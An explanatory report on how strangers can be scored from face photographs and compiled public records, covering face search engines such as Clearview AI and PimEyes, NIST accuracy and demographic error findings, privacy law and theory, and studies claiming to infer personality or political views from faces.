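# Scoring people from their faces and public data

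## What does it take to score a person from a face?

Person scoring means giving someone a number, a grade or a place on a list that other people use to decide how to treat them. Lenders and insurers have scored people for decades, mostly people who applied to them. Face recognition and the trade in personal records make it possible to score a stranger, starting from a photograph. This requires software that matches the photograph to a name, records filed under that name, a formula that turns the records into a score, and someone willing to act on the result. Companies and governments already use each of these parts, though seldom all together.

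In an invented example, a woman arrives early for a flat viewing, and a doorbell camera photographs her at the entrance. Software compares her face with photographs from the web and finds her in a local newspaper's picture of a rent protest, with her name in the caption. A second program looks up the name and returns an old eviction suit, which involved another woman with the same name. It also returns an income estimate from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal records about people who are not its customers. A third program uses these records to give her a score of 41 out of 100. Before she has filled in an application, the letting agent, who sees only the score, tells her the flat has gone. She never learns that anyone looked her up, so she cannot correct the mistake about the eviction suit.

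### The five steps

The case runs through five steps: capture, identify, link, score and act.

Capture means recording an image of a person with a camera. Building owners, shops and police forces do this, and anyone with a phone or camera glasses can too. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, operators can also run recognition on stored video, so they can use footage from cameras installed for other purposes.

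Identification takes the image and returns a name or a database entry. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, breaks this into three operations. Software first detects whether the image contains a face. It then computes a face template, a list of numbers used to compare faces. Finally, it compares the new template with a stored set, called the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score. Whoever holds the gallery usually runs this last step. That may be a police force, a shop, or a face search engine such as Clearview AI or PimEyes, which takes a photo of a face and returns other images of that person with the pages they came from. The output need not include a name, so a shop can recognise a man it has banned without knowing what he is called.

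Linking uses a person's name to compile a file on them. Data brokers and background-check companies do most of this work. Specialists call it record linkage, which means deciding whether records in different sources describe the same person. Names are an unreliable way to do this. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that even the FBI's criminal history files sometimes contained information about other people with similar names.

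Scoring turns the file into a number, a grade or a list status. A specialist vendor often does this, as SafeRent does for landlords, though some Chinese cities have scored their own residents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes one common method in its summary of a European court case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency's program assigned each person to a group with similar characteristics and used the past behaviour of the people in that group to predict whether that person would repay.

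Acting means using the score to decide how to treat someone, such as refusing them, asking for a larger deposit, having a guard follow them round a shop, or having the police stop them. The person who acts has often had no part in computing the score. In the SCHUFA case, the court held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Errors pass down the chain because each operator tends to accept the previous output without checking it. The letting agent cannot see that the score of 41 is based on someone else's court case. A wrong match at the identification step does even more damage, because every record that follows may be accurate but belong to the wrong person.

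### Verification, identification and trait inference

People use the term "facial recognition" for three tasks. Verification checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares its user's face with the owner's. Identification finds out who someone is by comparing their face with a whole gallery, in a one-to-many search. Trait inference estimates traits such as age, sex or mood from a person's appearance, without needing to know who they are.

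The first two tasks differ partly in how many comparisons they make. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. If that rate is one in a million, a thief who holds a stolen phone up to their own face has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it on that try. An operator who searches a gallery of 10 million strangers at the same setting should get about ten wrong matches. The tasks also differ because someone unlocking a phone claims an identity and wants the match to succeed, while someone in a one-to-many search may have claimed nothing.

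Trait inference is a form of classification, which differs from recognition. The National Academies explain that recognition compares two images, whereas classification analyses one. Their report excludes classification from its scope and describes past attempts to determine criminality or sexuality from faces as debunked pseudoscience. If trait inference did work for qualities like honesty, an operator could score a person directly from the captured image, without finding their name or records.

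Official usage often blurs these tasks. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, that put all of them under one term. The Service also describes two bills in the same Congress with incompatible definitions. One, on housing, would cover systems that infer emotions, associations or location, while the other would cover only systems that establish identity. A broad definition in a ban can cover phone unlocking, and a narrow one can miss software that rates strangers without naming them. The EU's AI Act defines verification, identification, categorisation and emotion recognition separately, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows.

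### Ambient scoring and the ordinary credit check

Scoring is ambient when the person does not apply, consent or know. The nearest legal term is "remote biometric identification", which the AI Act defines as covering systems that identify people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". The European Commission's guidance includes a system that compares someone's picture with indexed pictures from the internet, but excludes a camera at a stadium gate that looks for banned fans, because people have to step up to the camera to get in. "Ambient" is broader and can cover that camera too, since a fan may not know that it compares faces and can decline only by missing the match.

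Faces suit this kind of use unusually well. A person can leave a phone at home, with some inconvenience, but the National Academies consider it unrealistic in most circumstances to avoid showing one's face. They also say it is hard to tell whether a given camera is running recognition. Even when people know, it sometimes makes little difference. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone and search for a match. The Congressional Research Service reports that ICE has no duty to let people opt out and keeps each photograph for 15 years.

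In an ordinary credit check, the borrower applies, gives a name and expects the lender to look at debts and repayments, so the lender doesn't need a camera or a face search. The borrower also learns the outcome and, in the EU, can ask how the score was produced. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a second ruling, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that entitles people to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated decision, but this right is of little use to people who don't know they have been scored.

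The credit check also differs in the data it uses. The AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, or rating people on their social behaviour or personal traits in ways that affect how they are treated. Credit scoring stays outside the ban if it relies on relevant financial data and leads to proportionate treatment. A lender that used data from unrelated parts of the borrower's life could lose that protection, even if the borrower had signed an application.

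### Why public facts can harm when compiled

The woman at the door may still have lost some privacy, even though everything the software found about her, apart from the broker's guess at her income, was open to anyone. In *Reporters Committee*, a CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal history file, or rap sheet, of Charles Medico, whose family company a state crime commission had described as dominated by organised crime. They wanted only matters of public record, and they argued that Medico's privacy interest in those was close to zero. All nine justices sided against them, and seven joined the main opinion.

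The U.S. Supreme Court based that opinion on the effort needed to gather the records. Records of Medico's arrests, if there were any, were scattered across courthouses, county archives and police stations. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find there after a diligent search and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It adopted the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for the protection that scattering gives. The justices reasoned that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the facts if they had been freely available. They also considered time, because a computer keeps what neighbours would have forgotten, and the FBI normally kept its files until the subject turned 80. They recognised that if a reporter could have the file, so could anyone deciding whether to hire Medico, rent him a house or lend him money.

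The ruling is narrower than its language suggests, because it interprets only one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies release. A footnote distinguishes the exemption's meaning from what the Constitution or privacy tort law protects, and cites *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), under which a state may not punish someone for publishing a rape victim's name taken from public records. The holding does not cover a private company that carries out the diligent search itself, for every county at once.

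The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, described the same problem without government involvement. One passer-by sees a man in chinos and a blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth notices him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each learns little, but anyone who holds all four observations has a profile of the man and can sell it to people he would never have told. Passing on even a single record can do harm. The murderer of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer had traced her through driver records, which the state had collected for a different purpose.

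Nissenbaum calls what goes wrong here a breach of contextual integrity. On this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes a flow fully by specifying the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. One of her examples of an acceptable flow is a tenant giving a building owner details of their finances. The invented case has the same subject and recipient, but calling the records public hides three changes. The sender is now a broker or a search program, the information includes attendance at a protest, and the terms have gone from "given in support of an application" to "taken without the applicant's knowledge".

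A breach of this kind can still be justified at the theory's second stage, if the new flow serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the setting, well enough. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that judges who applied this test would tend to side with companies, because such an open-ended test favors whichever side can afford the better argument. In the case of the woman at the door, the landlord's lawyers would say that renting depends on reliable tenants and that more data helps find them. Diamantis is predicting how judges would behave rather than counting rulings, but this seems plausible. It suggests that contextual integrity is more useful for identifying what changed than for deciding who should win.

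The opposing view holds that anyone may use facts that are in the open. Nissenbaum sets it out fairly and calls it the "knock-down" argument. Someone who walks through town in a red sweater cannot require other people to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, and a rule forcing them to do so would restrict their liberty for the sake of something trivial. A US federal appeals court applied related reasoning in 1992, when it approved of tax agents reassembling documents that a suspect had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide and thrown out. Hoan Ton-That, a founder of Clearview AI, has likewise claimed a First Amendment right to the public photographs his company collected. The argument has force, because a general rule against compiling public records would hinder journalists as much as landlords. The people who lost in *Reporters Committee* were journalists looking into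 a defence contractor and its alleged dealings with a corrupt congressman.

This argument is weaker for the compiled file, which no passer-by ever saw. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM of actual and inferred details about some 120 million Americans, including household income. They dropped it after about 30,000 letters of protest, but insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy. The compilation must have added something to the scattered facts, or there would have been little to sell. As Nissenbaum puts it, "Assemblages are valuable for the very reasons that their subjects resent them." The argument also defends only looking and speaking, so it does not cover refusing someone a flat. A person could accept that every record in the file is free to read and still think that the landlord should tell the applicant which ones affected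 the decision.

### Which systems perform which steps

None of the systems below carries out the full process of matching a stranger's photograph to outside records, scoring the person, and then refusing them. A watchlist is a gallery of people an operator wants to be alerted about, and being on one counts as a score.

| System | Capture | Identify | Link | Score | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
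| Face search engines (Clearview AI, PimEyes) | No | Yes | Partly: source pages | No | No |
| Tenant screening (SafeRent) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Landlord decides |
| Chinese city social credit pilots | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shop watchlists | Yes | Yes | No | List status | Yes |
| Police watchlists | Yes | Yes | Police records | List status | Yes |
| Mobile Fortify (ICE) | Yes | Yes | Government records | No | Yes |
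| Camera glasses joined to a face search engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

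## How does a face search engine find a name?

The user of a face search engine finds the name on the pages it returns, in a caption, a profile or a staff list. The engine does not work out the name itself. In the invented case of the flat viewing, the name came from a newspaper caption. Without that caption, the search would have found only a photo of an unnamed woman at a protest.

### From photograph to web address

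A face search engine does most of its processing before anyone searches. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads pictures and records the address of each one. Other software finds the faces in those pictures, then rotates and crops each face so that the eyes and mouth are in a standard position. A neural network converts each cropped face into a face template, a list of usually a few hundred numbers, and the engine stores the template with the picture's address.

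The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition. According to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the metadata stored with each template may include a name or only context, such as that an unknown person was seen in London on 7 July 2005. For a face search engine, the metadata is a web address, so a good match can still leave the user without a name or with the wrong one. For example, a team photograph with five names underneath doesn't always make clear which name belongs to which face.

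Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce different ones. The individual numbers in a template do not measure anything as simple as the width of a nose. A trained network can process faces that were not in its training data, so an engine can add new people to its gallery every day without retraining the network.

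When a user uploads a photograph, it goes through the same detection, cropping and conversion. The engine then needs a measure of how similar two templates are. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two templates. The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers. The score is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. With toy templates of two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

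The operator picks a threshold and treats any score at or above it as a match. A higher threshold lets through fewer strangers but misses more true matches. The scores are not probabilities, so a result labelled "92%" does not mean a 92% chance that the search has found the right person. Every developer also uses its own scale, and NIST mentions scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. In the talk *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, which was a strong match, while a 2014 algorithm from NEC scored it at 0.562, which was a failure. Two strangers would reach Paravision's score less than once in two million comparisons with its algorithm, but they would reach NEC's score about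 once in 500 comparisons with NEC's.

The last step is the search. The simplest method, which many developers use, is to compare the new template with every template in the gallery and sort the scores. Others build a graph in advance, linking each template to others that resemble it, so that a search can follow these links to closer matches and skip most of the gallery. This nearest-neighbour search is much faster but occasionally misses the best match. NIST also notes that deleting somebody from such a structure "may not be a simple operation".

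### The arithmetic of scale

The ten wrong matches expected from a gallery of 10 million strangers come from multiplying the size of the gallery, $N$, by the false match rate, or FMR:

$$\text{expected false matches} \approx N \times \text{FMR}$$

Multiplying a billion faces by a false match rate of one in a million gives about 1,000 wrong candidates per search. NIST uses that rate by default to compare algorithms in its one-to-one tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Clearview AI's gallery now holds more than 70 billion images, so by the same calculation the company would need a rate of about one in 70 billion to expect a single wrong match per search. A threshold that strict would also reject many correct matches.

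Among other things, the formula assumes that the false match rate is the same for everybody. In practice, the rate depends on who is in the photograph and who is in the gallery. NIST gives the example of a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the algorithm confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. Although women make up only a fifth of the gallery, a thousand searches for women who are not in it produce about 200 false matches, compared with about 8 for a thousand such searches for men.

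A published false match rate may also come from harder comparisons than are typical in a web gallery. NIST advises measuring the rate on pairs of people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, because algorithms are most likely to confuse them. Most of a billion faces from around the world will differ from the searched person in at least one of these respects, which should bring the actual number of false matches below 1,000, perhaps far below. Relatives raise the number again, especially identical twins, who Grother shows score much like two pictures of the same person. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022.

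Gallery size is also measured in images rather than people. If a look-alike has 40 photographs online, one resemblance can produce 40 wrong candidates, so 1,000 wrong candidates may come from far fewer than 1,000 strangers. This clustering doesn't change the expected total, but it makes the usual formula for the chance of at least one wrong match, $1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$, inaccurate, because the formula treats every comparison as independent. Some search methods fit the model even less well because they skip most comparisons or rescale scores according to the rest of the gallery. NIST says false positives from these methods may stay constant as the gallery grows, and recommends testing them separately. The figure of 1,000 is therefore a reasonable indication of the scale of the problem for a simple search, but it doesn't reliably predict the results of a particular product.

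### What the top results conceal

Users rarely see 1,000 candidates, because the engine sorts them and shows the best few. This works extremely well when the person is in the gallery. The number of look-alikes matters little if the true match ranks above them all. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms, using photographs of himself from 2003 to 2021. The portrait came first with a high score, even when the photograph showed him in full profile.

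A sorted list has a top result even when the person is not in the gallery. In that case, a system that always returns eight faces will return eight strangers, so Grother puts its false alarm rate at 100%. These strangers are the closest lookalikes among millions or billions of faces, so a larger gallery makes the wrong answers more convincing. The user cannot tell from the order of the list whether the person is in the gallery.

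A threshold helps because it allows a search to return nothing. In Grother's sketch of how Clearview AI works, a search with the threshold at 45 returns nothing, but the user can then lower it to 42 and get two "leads", with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The protection therefore depends partly on the user accepting that the search found nobody.

The other protection is a person who reviews the candidates, but people are bad at matching faces they don't know. In one test reviewed in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), 300 untrained people judged whether pairs of photographs taken in ideal conditions showed the same person, and got 89.9% right. In another, where pose, lighting and expression varied, 60 people got 66% right; guessing would have given 50%. Neither test drew its look-alikes from a search of a billion faces, so people reviewing real search results may well do worse.

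Reviewers can make up for some of this with context, such as whether the person on the page lives in the right city or is the right age. Grother also thinks people may be better than software at ruling out a match, for instance by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the photographs, but a user who wants a name has little reason to look for such a feature.

### How accurate are current algorithms?

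The best algorithms rarely fail on good photographs, and even ordinary ones do well. In NIST's March 2026 one-to-one results, an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photographs. Biometric Update reports that it missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

Recent absolute error rates for one-to-many search are harder to find. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it ranked first in NIST's largest test, a search of mugshots from 12 million people. It also reported that its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission, but its press release gives no error rates.

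These results come from favourable conditions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Algorithms were improving quickly, and Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* reports that the company had cut its miss rates by up to 95% in two years. Newer algorithms can also match harder images. In Grother's examples of successful searches for his 2004 portrait, the most sharply turned head was at 60 degrees with algorithms from about 2023, and in full profile by 2026. But these examples use only one man's pictures, so they don't show how often such searches fail, and Grother still lists very poor photographs among the remaining causes of error.

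Age still causes errors, especially for people who were young in the gallery photograph. Grother reports that one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when it searched for them ten years after border officials had photographed them as young teenagers. The same algorithm was most accurate for people between 30 and 60.

### Differences by sex, age and origin

Misses and false matches vary between groups for different reasons. Misses depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two examples, lighting that underexposes dark skin and a camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall or short person. Better photography can reduce these misses. False matches between strangers are more common in some groups than in others even with pristine portraits. One cause is training data with too few people from a group, which leaves the network worse at telling its members apart.

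False match rates also differ between groups much more than miss rates do. In December 2019, NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often varied by factors below 3. Newer tests still show wide gaps. NIST tested an algorithm from the company Innovatrics at a single threshold, using good frontal portraits of different people from the same country, sex and age group. The algorithm confused two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

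One-to-many search shows the same pattern. In NIST's test gallery of about 350,000 people, one algorithm produced false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. Part of this gap arises because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, which gave the first group more chances of a false match. Adjusting for that difference, a factor of a little over three, still leaves a ratio of around 60. Some developers do far better. For another algorithm in the same results, no group's false alarm rate was more than three times that of East European women.

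An operator cannot easily correct for this by setting a different threshold for each group, because the system usually can't adjust its settings to suit the person in the photograph. NIST suggests choosing the threshold that suits the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

### Why laboratory rates do not carry over to the street

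Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the user has a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. A search using a photograph taken across a street can fail to meet several of these conditions at once. The face may be small, blurred, turned away or half in shadow, and the user usually doesn't know whether the person is in the gallery.

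Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that software comparing faces of only 32 by 24 pixels can give two strangers a high score. A turned head raises both kinds of error. An operator who chose a threshold using passport-style portraits may therefore get more false matches from street photographs than the published rate implies, as well as the misses they probably expected.

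Critics say NIST's test images are too ideal. NIST accepts that its images don't cover every kind of degradation, but points out that false match rates vary widely between demographic groups even with good images. Poor photographs might make those differences larger or smaller depending on the algorithm, and NIST says this still needs study. This is a reasonable defence of the demographic findings, but it does little to establish the error rate for poor photographs, such as a phone picture taken at dusk.

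Tests outside NIST can overstate accuracy. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) examines people who appear both in the data used to train face recognition models and in the public benchmarks used to test them. It finds that this overlap inflates accuracy by about ten times at the low false match rates that a large gallery requires. NIST avoids this problem by keeping its test photographs secret, but *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) points out that this also prevents independent experts from checking them. That study offers a cheaper method that outsiders can run and applies it to five commercial cloud services, none of which is a face search engine.

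The galleries also differ in scale. NIST's largest covers 12 million people, while Clearview AI's holds nearly 6,000 times as many images, most of them not taken for face recognition. NIST tests the algorithms that developers send it, so its results for Clearview AI apply to the company's matching software, but not directly to searches of its web gallery.

### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI in New York in 2017. The company was almost unknown until January 2020, when *The New York Times* revealed that police forces were using it to search pictures collected from across the web, including social media. Within weeks, Google, YouTube, Facebook and Venmo sent letters telling the company to stop taking images from their sites. Clearview kept collecting them, and its gallery grew from a claimed 10 billion images in October 2021 to more than 70 billion.

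Clearview AI initially said that it sold only to law enforcement, but a data breach in early 2020 showed that 2,200 organisations in 27 countries had accounts, many of them private businesses. Potential investors had access too, and the billionaire John Catsimatidis used the app to identify a man his daughter was dating. The company gave free trials to individual police officers, often without their departments' involvement, and its welcome emails encouraged them to "see if you can reach 100 searches".

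Since a 2022 legal settlement, Clearview AI has restricted its US sales of face recognition to government bodies. It reported about a million law enforcement searches in 2022 and about two million in 2023. Its current customers include ICE, which signed a $9.2 million contract in 2025, and US Customs and Border Protection, which signed a one-year, $225,000 contract in February 2026. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a smaller customer, published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the bureau had already been using the software for months.

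Clearview AI first submitted its software to NIST in 2021, starting with the one-to-one test. Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* reports that in the one-to-many test that November, the software did best in investigation mode, where a human reviews a list of candidates. The company said it had the top result of any US developer. It had previously advertised accuracy of 98.6%, 99.6% and 100%, based on tests by people connected with the company.

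Clearview AI is developing a tool that would follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*). The test version can find possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts, according to Lacsina in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. This would bring most of the linking step into the same product. The company argues that a British order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

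### PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID

Clearview AI has the largest gallery of the three but does not sell searches to the public, while PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID sell them to anyone. Two programmers in Poland started PimEyes in 2017, and Giorgi Gobronidze, an academic in Georgia, later bought it. PimEyes presents its service as a way for people to find pictures of themselves. FaceCheck.ID presents itself mainly as a way to check whether an online acquaintance is genuine.

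| | Clearview AI | PimEyes | FaceCheck.ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public web, including social media | Public web, excluding social media by its own account | Public web, including social media and mugshot sites |
| Access | In the US, government bodies | Anyone | Anyone |
| Price | Negotiated contracts | From about $30 a month in 2022 | Prepaid credits |
| Opt-out | Residents of some US states | On request | On request |
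| Safeguards | Official accounts; a match threshold that users can lower | Terms limit whose face users may upload, but the company does not verify it; a block on children's faces since 2023 | A score with each result; no check on whose face the user uploads |

In the best-known independent test of PimEyes, *The New York Times* searched for a dozen of its journalists in 2022, with their consent. PimEyes found photographs of all twelve, including some they had never seen. Sunglasses, masks and turned heads did not prevent matches. But the test was small, and journalists probably have more pictures online than most people. It also did not measure how often PimEyes returns photographs of a stranger when the person searched for is not in its database. The test is good evidence that PimEyes can find people who are in its database. That ability was enough for two students to connect PimEyes to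 camera glasses in their I-XRAY demonstration.

Opting out gives limited protection. A person has to know the service exists and send it a photograph so that it can recognise the face to hide. They then have to do the same with every other engine. The original pictures stay on the web, where a new company can collect them.

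## Can a score be read from the face alone?

Opting out of face search engines doesn't protect people from trait inference, because software can score a photo of a face without first searching for who it is. In the invented example of the flat viewing, software could give the woman a low score for a trait such as conscientiousness from the doorbell picture alone.

Arguments about inferring character, ability or risk from faces tend to mix up three questions: whether photographs of faces carry any statistical signal about character, whether that signal comes from the face or from how someone took the picture, and whether acting on it would be fair. Someone can believe the signal exists and still think that it comes mostly from camera angles, or that no employer should use it.

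### Physiognomy and its revival

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from the face. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces it back to ancient Mesopotamia. In the late 19th century the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed he could recognise future criminals by their faces, and an article from McGill University connects such claims to eugenics and Nazi Germany. This history explains much of the hostility to newer work, but that work has faults of its own.

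Wu and Zhang trained classifiers on fewer than 2,000 identity photographs of Chinese men and reported that the best one could tell convicted men from others 89.5% of the time. Andrews and colleagues looked at the six pictures that Wu and Zhang published. The convicted men seemed older and glum, in black T-shirts, while the others were younger and smiling, in white collars and jackets. Convictions also depend on whom the police arrest, which varies with social class.

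Even if the 89.5% accuracy were genuine, the classifier would be little use for picking criminals out of a crowd. If one man in a hundred had a conviction, and the classifier were equally accurate for men with and without convictions, it would flag about 1,130 of every 10,000 men, of whom only about 90 would have a conviction. Wu and Zhang later accused critics of overlooking this problem in taking the study to mean that the method might work in practice.

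Wang and Kosinski predicted sexual orientation from pictures on social media profiles, with reported accuracy of 81% for men and 71% for women. They argued that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. According to Andrews and colleagues, the classifier relied on glasses, make-up and facial hair, and above all on head tilt and camera angle.

### The MBA photographs

The best-known recent study, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue, 2025), tested whether personality scores computed from LinkedIn photographs would predict how people's careers went. It covered 96,909 people (70,593 men and 26,316 women) who had graduated from full-time MBA programmes at 110 leading US business schools between 2000 and 2023 and had taken their first job afterwards in the US.

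The scoring software came from Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, used photographs and questionnaires from 12,447 Russian-speaking volunteers. The questionnaire measured the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One neural network reduced each face to 128 numbers, much as a face search engine does, and a second was trained to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers. For 1,245 people not included in the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.14 for openness in women to 0.36 for conscientiousness in men, with a mean of 0.243. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

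Guenzel and colleagues used an updated version, based on 128,453 people, to give each graduate five scores. They then regressed career outcomes on these scores, controlling for race, age, attractiveness and features of the picture such as blur, glasses and smiling. The table compares the fifth of graduates whose scores were most "desirable" with the fifth whose scores were least desirable. "Desirable" means whichever mix of traits the regression associated with the better outcome.

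| Difference between top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First pay after the MBA, adjusting only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| First pay, with all controls, including school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Rank of business school, with controls | 2.6 places | 6.6 places |
| Pay growth up to the fifth year, with controls | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Time with first employer, with controls | 20% | 37% |

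For comparison, the gap in first pay between Black and white graduates, with the same controls, was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The photo scores also had little to do with grades or test results, so they could give employers new information. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the paper impressive, while Gizmodo's *We're doing AI phrenology again* likened the work to phrenology.

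The differences look large partly because they compare the two ends of a very big sample. On their own, the five scores explained 0.1% of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2% among women. Guenzel and colleagues accept that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but point out that school rank also explains little and employers use it anyway.

The pay figures are estimates too. LinkedIn profiles do not show salaries, so the data supplier, Revelio Labs, inferred them from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority. The study therefore links photographs to the kinds of job people held, but provides much weaker evidence about what any of them earned.

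The scores also may not measure personality in this group. The graduates did not take a personality test, so nobody could check the software's predictions against one. Among Kachur's male volunteers, questionnaire scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness had a correlation of 0.41, but the photo scores for the same traits had a correlation of −0.30 among the male graduates. Differences between MBA graduates and Russian volunteers, or changes to the software in between, might explain the reversal, but it is still a reason to be careful about assuming that the photo scores measure the traits they are named after.

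The same trait score can go with better or worse results, depending on the outcome and the person's sex. Higher extraversion was associated with attending a lower-ranked school but earning more in the first job. Higher conscientiousness was associated with faster pay growth for men and slower pay growth for women.

The latest version of the study, from 2026, covers the same graduates, so it is not an independent replication. Guenzel and colleagues also report in this version that people earn more when the traits inferred from their photos suit their occupation.

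### What a weak correlation means for one person

Suppose that a trait and its prediction both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The chance that someone is above average, given an above-average prediction, is

$$P(\text{above average} \mid \text{predicted above average}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from writing the trait as $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $X$ is the prediction, $Z$ is everything the prediction misses, and all three are measured from their averages. On a graph of $X$ against $Z$, people spread out equally in all directions from the centre. Those with above-average predictions occupy half of the graph, an angle of $\pi$. Of these people, the ones who really are above average occupy a wedge with an angle of $\pi/2 + \arcsin \rho$. Dividing that angle by $\pi$ gives the formula.

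At a correlation of 0.2, the software would be right 56% of the time when guessing which of two random people scores higher on a trait, against 50% for a coin toss. At Kachur's mean correlation of 0.243, it would be right 58% of the time, and at the best result, 0.36, only 62%.

If an employer with 1,000 applicants rejected the lower half using a score that has a correlation of 0.2 with the trait it predicts, it would keep about 282 of the 500 applicants who are above average and reject the other 218. Choosing at random would keep about 250. Being more selective helps a little, since about 61% of applicants in the top fifth of scores would be above average, compared with about 56% in the top half.

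Defenders reply that small advantages add up. Kachur and colleagues argue that a selection method becomes more valuable as the number of decisions grows, and this one is fast and cheap. An employer making thousands of hires might well gain from 32 extra good candidates per 1,000 applicants. *Strategic CSR privacy* (Chandler, 2026), a newsletter post about a column in *The Economist*, repeats the objection that "aggregate patterns do not tell you how an individual will perform." Both points are correct. The employer benefits on average, but the 218 people it wrongly turns away are harmed.

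### Is the signal in the face or in the photograph?

The strongest evidence for a signal in the face itself concerns politics. For *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation* (2023), Kosinski and two colleagues photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with standardised pose, expression and grooming. After they controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, an algorithm's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with political views, and human raters' predictions had a correlation of 0.21. The researchers compare this with how well job interviews predict success at work. The algorithm also predicted the views of 3,401 politicians from ordinary photographs, with a correlation of about 0.13.

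Andrews and colleagues think that the participants' heads moved. The algorithm relied mostly on the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lips and edge of the jaw, whose proportions change most when someone tilts their head. Conservatives' lower faces would then look larger only because they held their chins a little higher. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the correlation is still real, but the software is detecting posture. The result for politicians doesn't settle the matter, since they may tilt their heads in the same way. The critics suggest that next time the researchers use a bite bar, which people grip in their teeth to keep their heads still.

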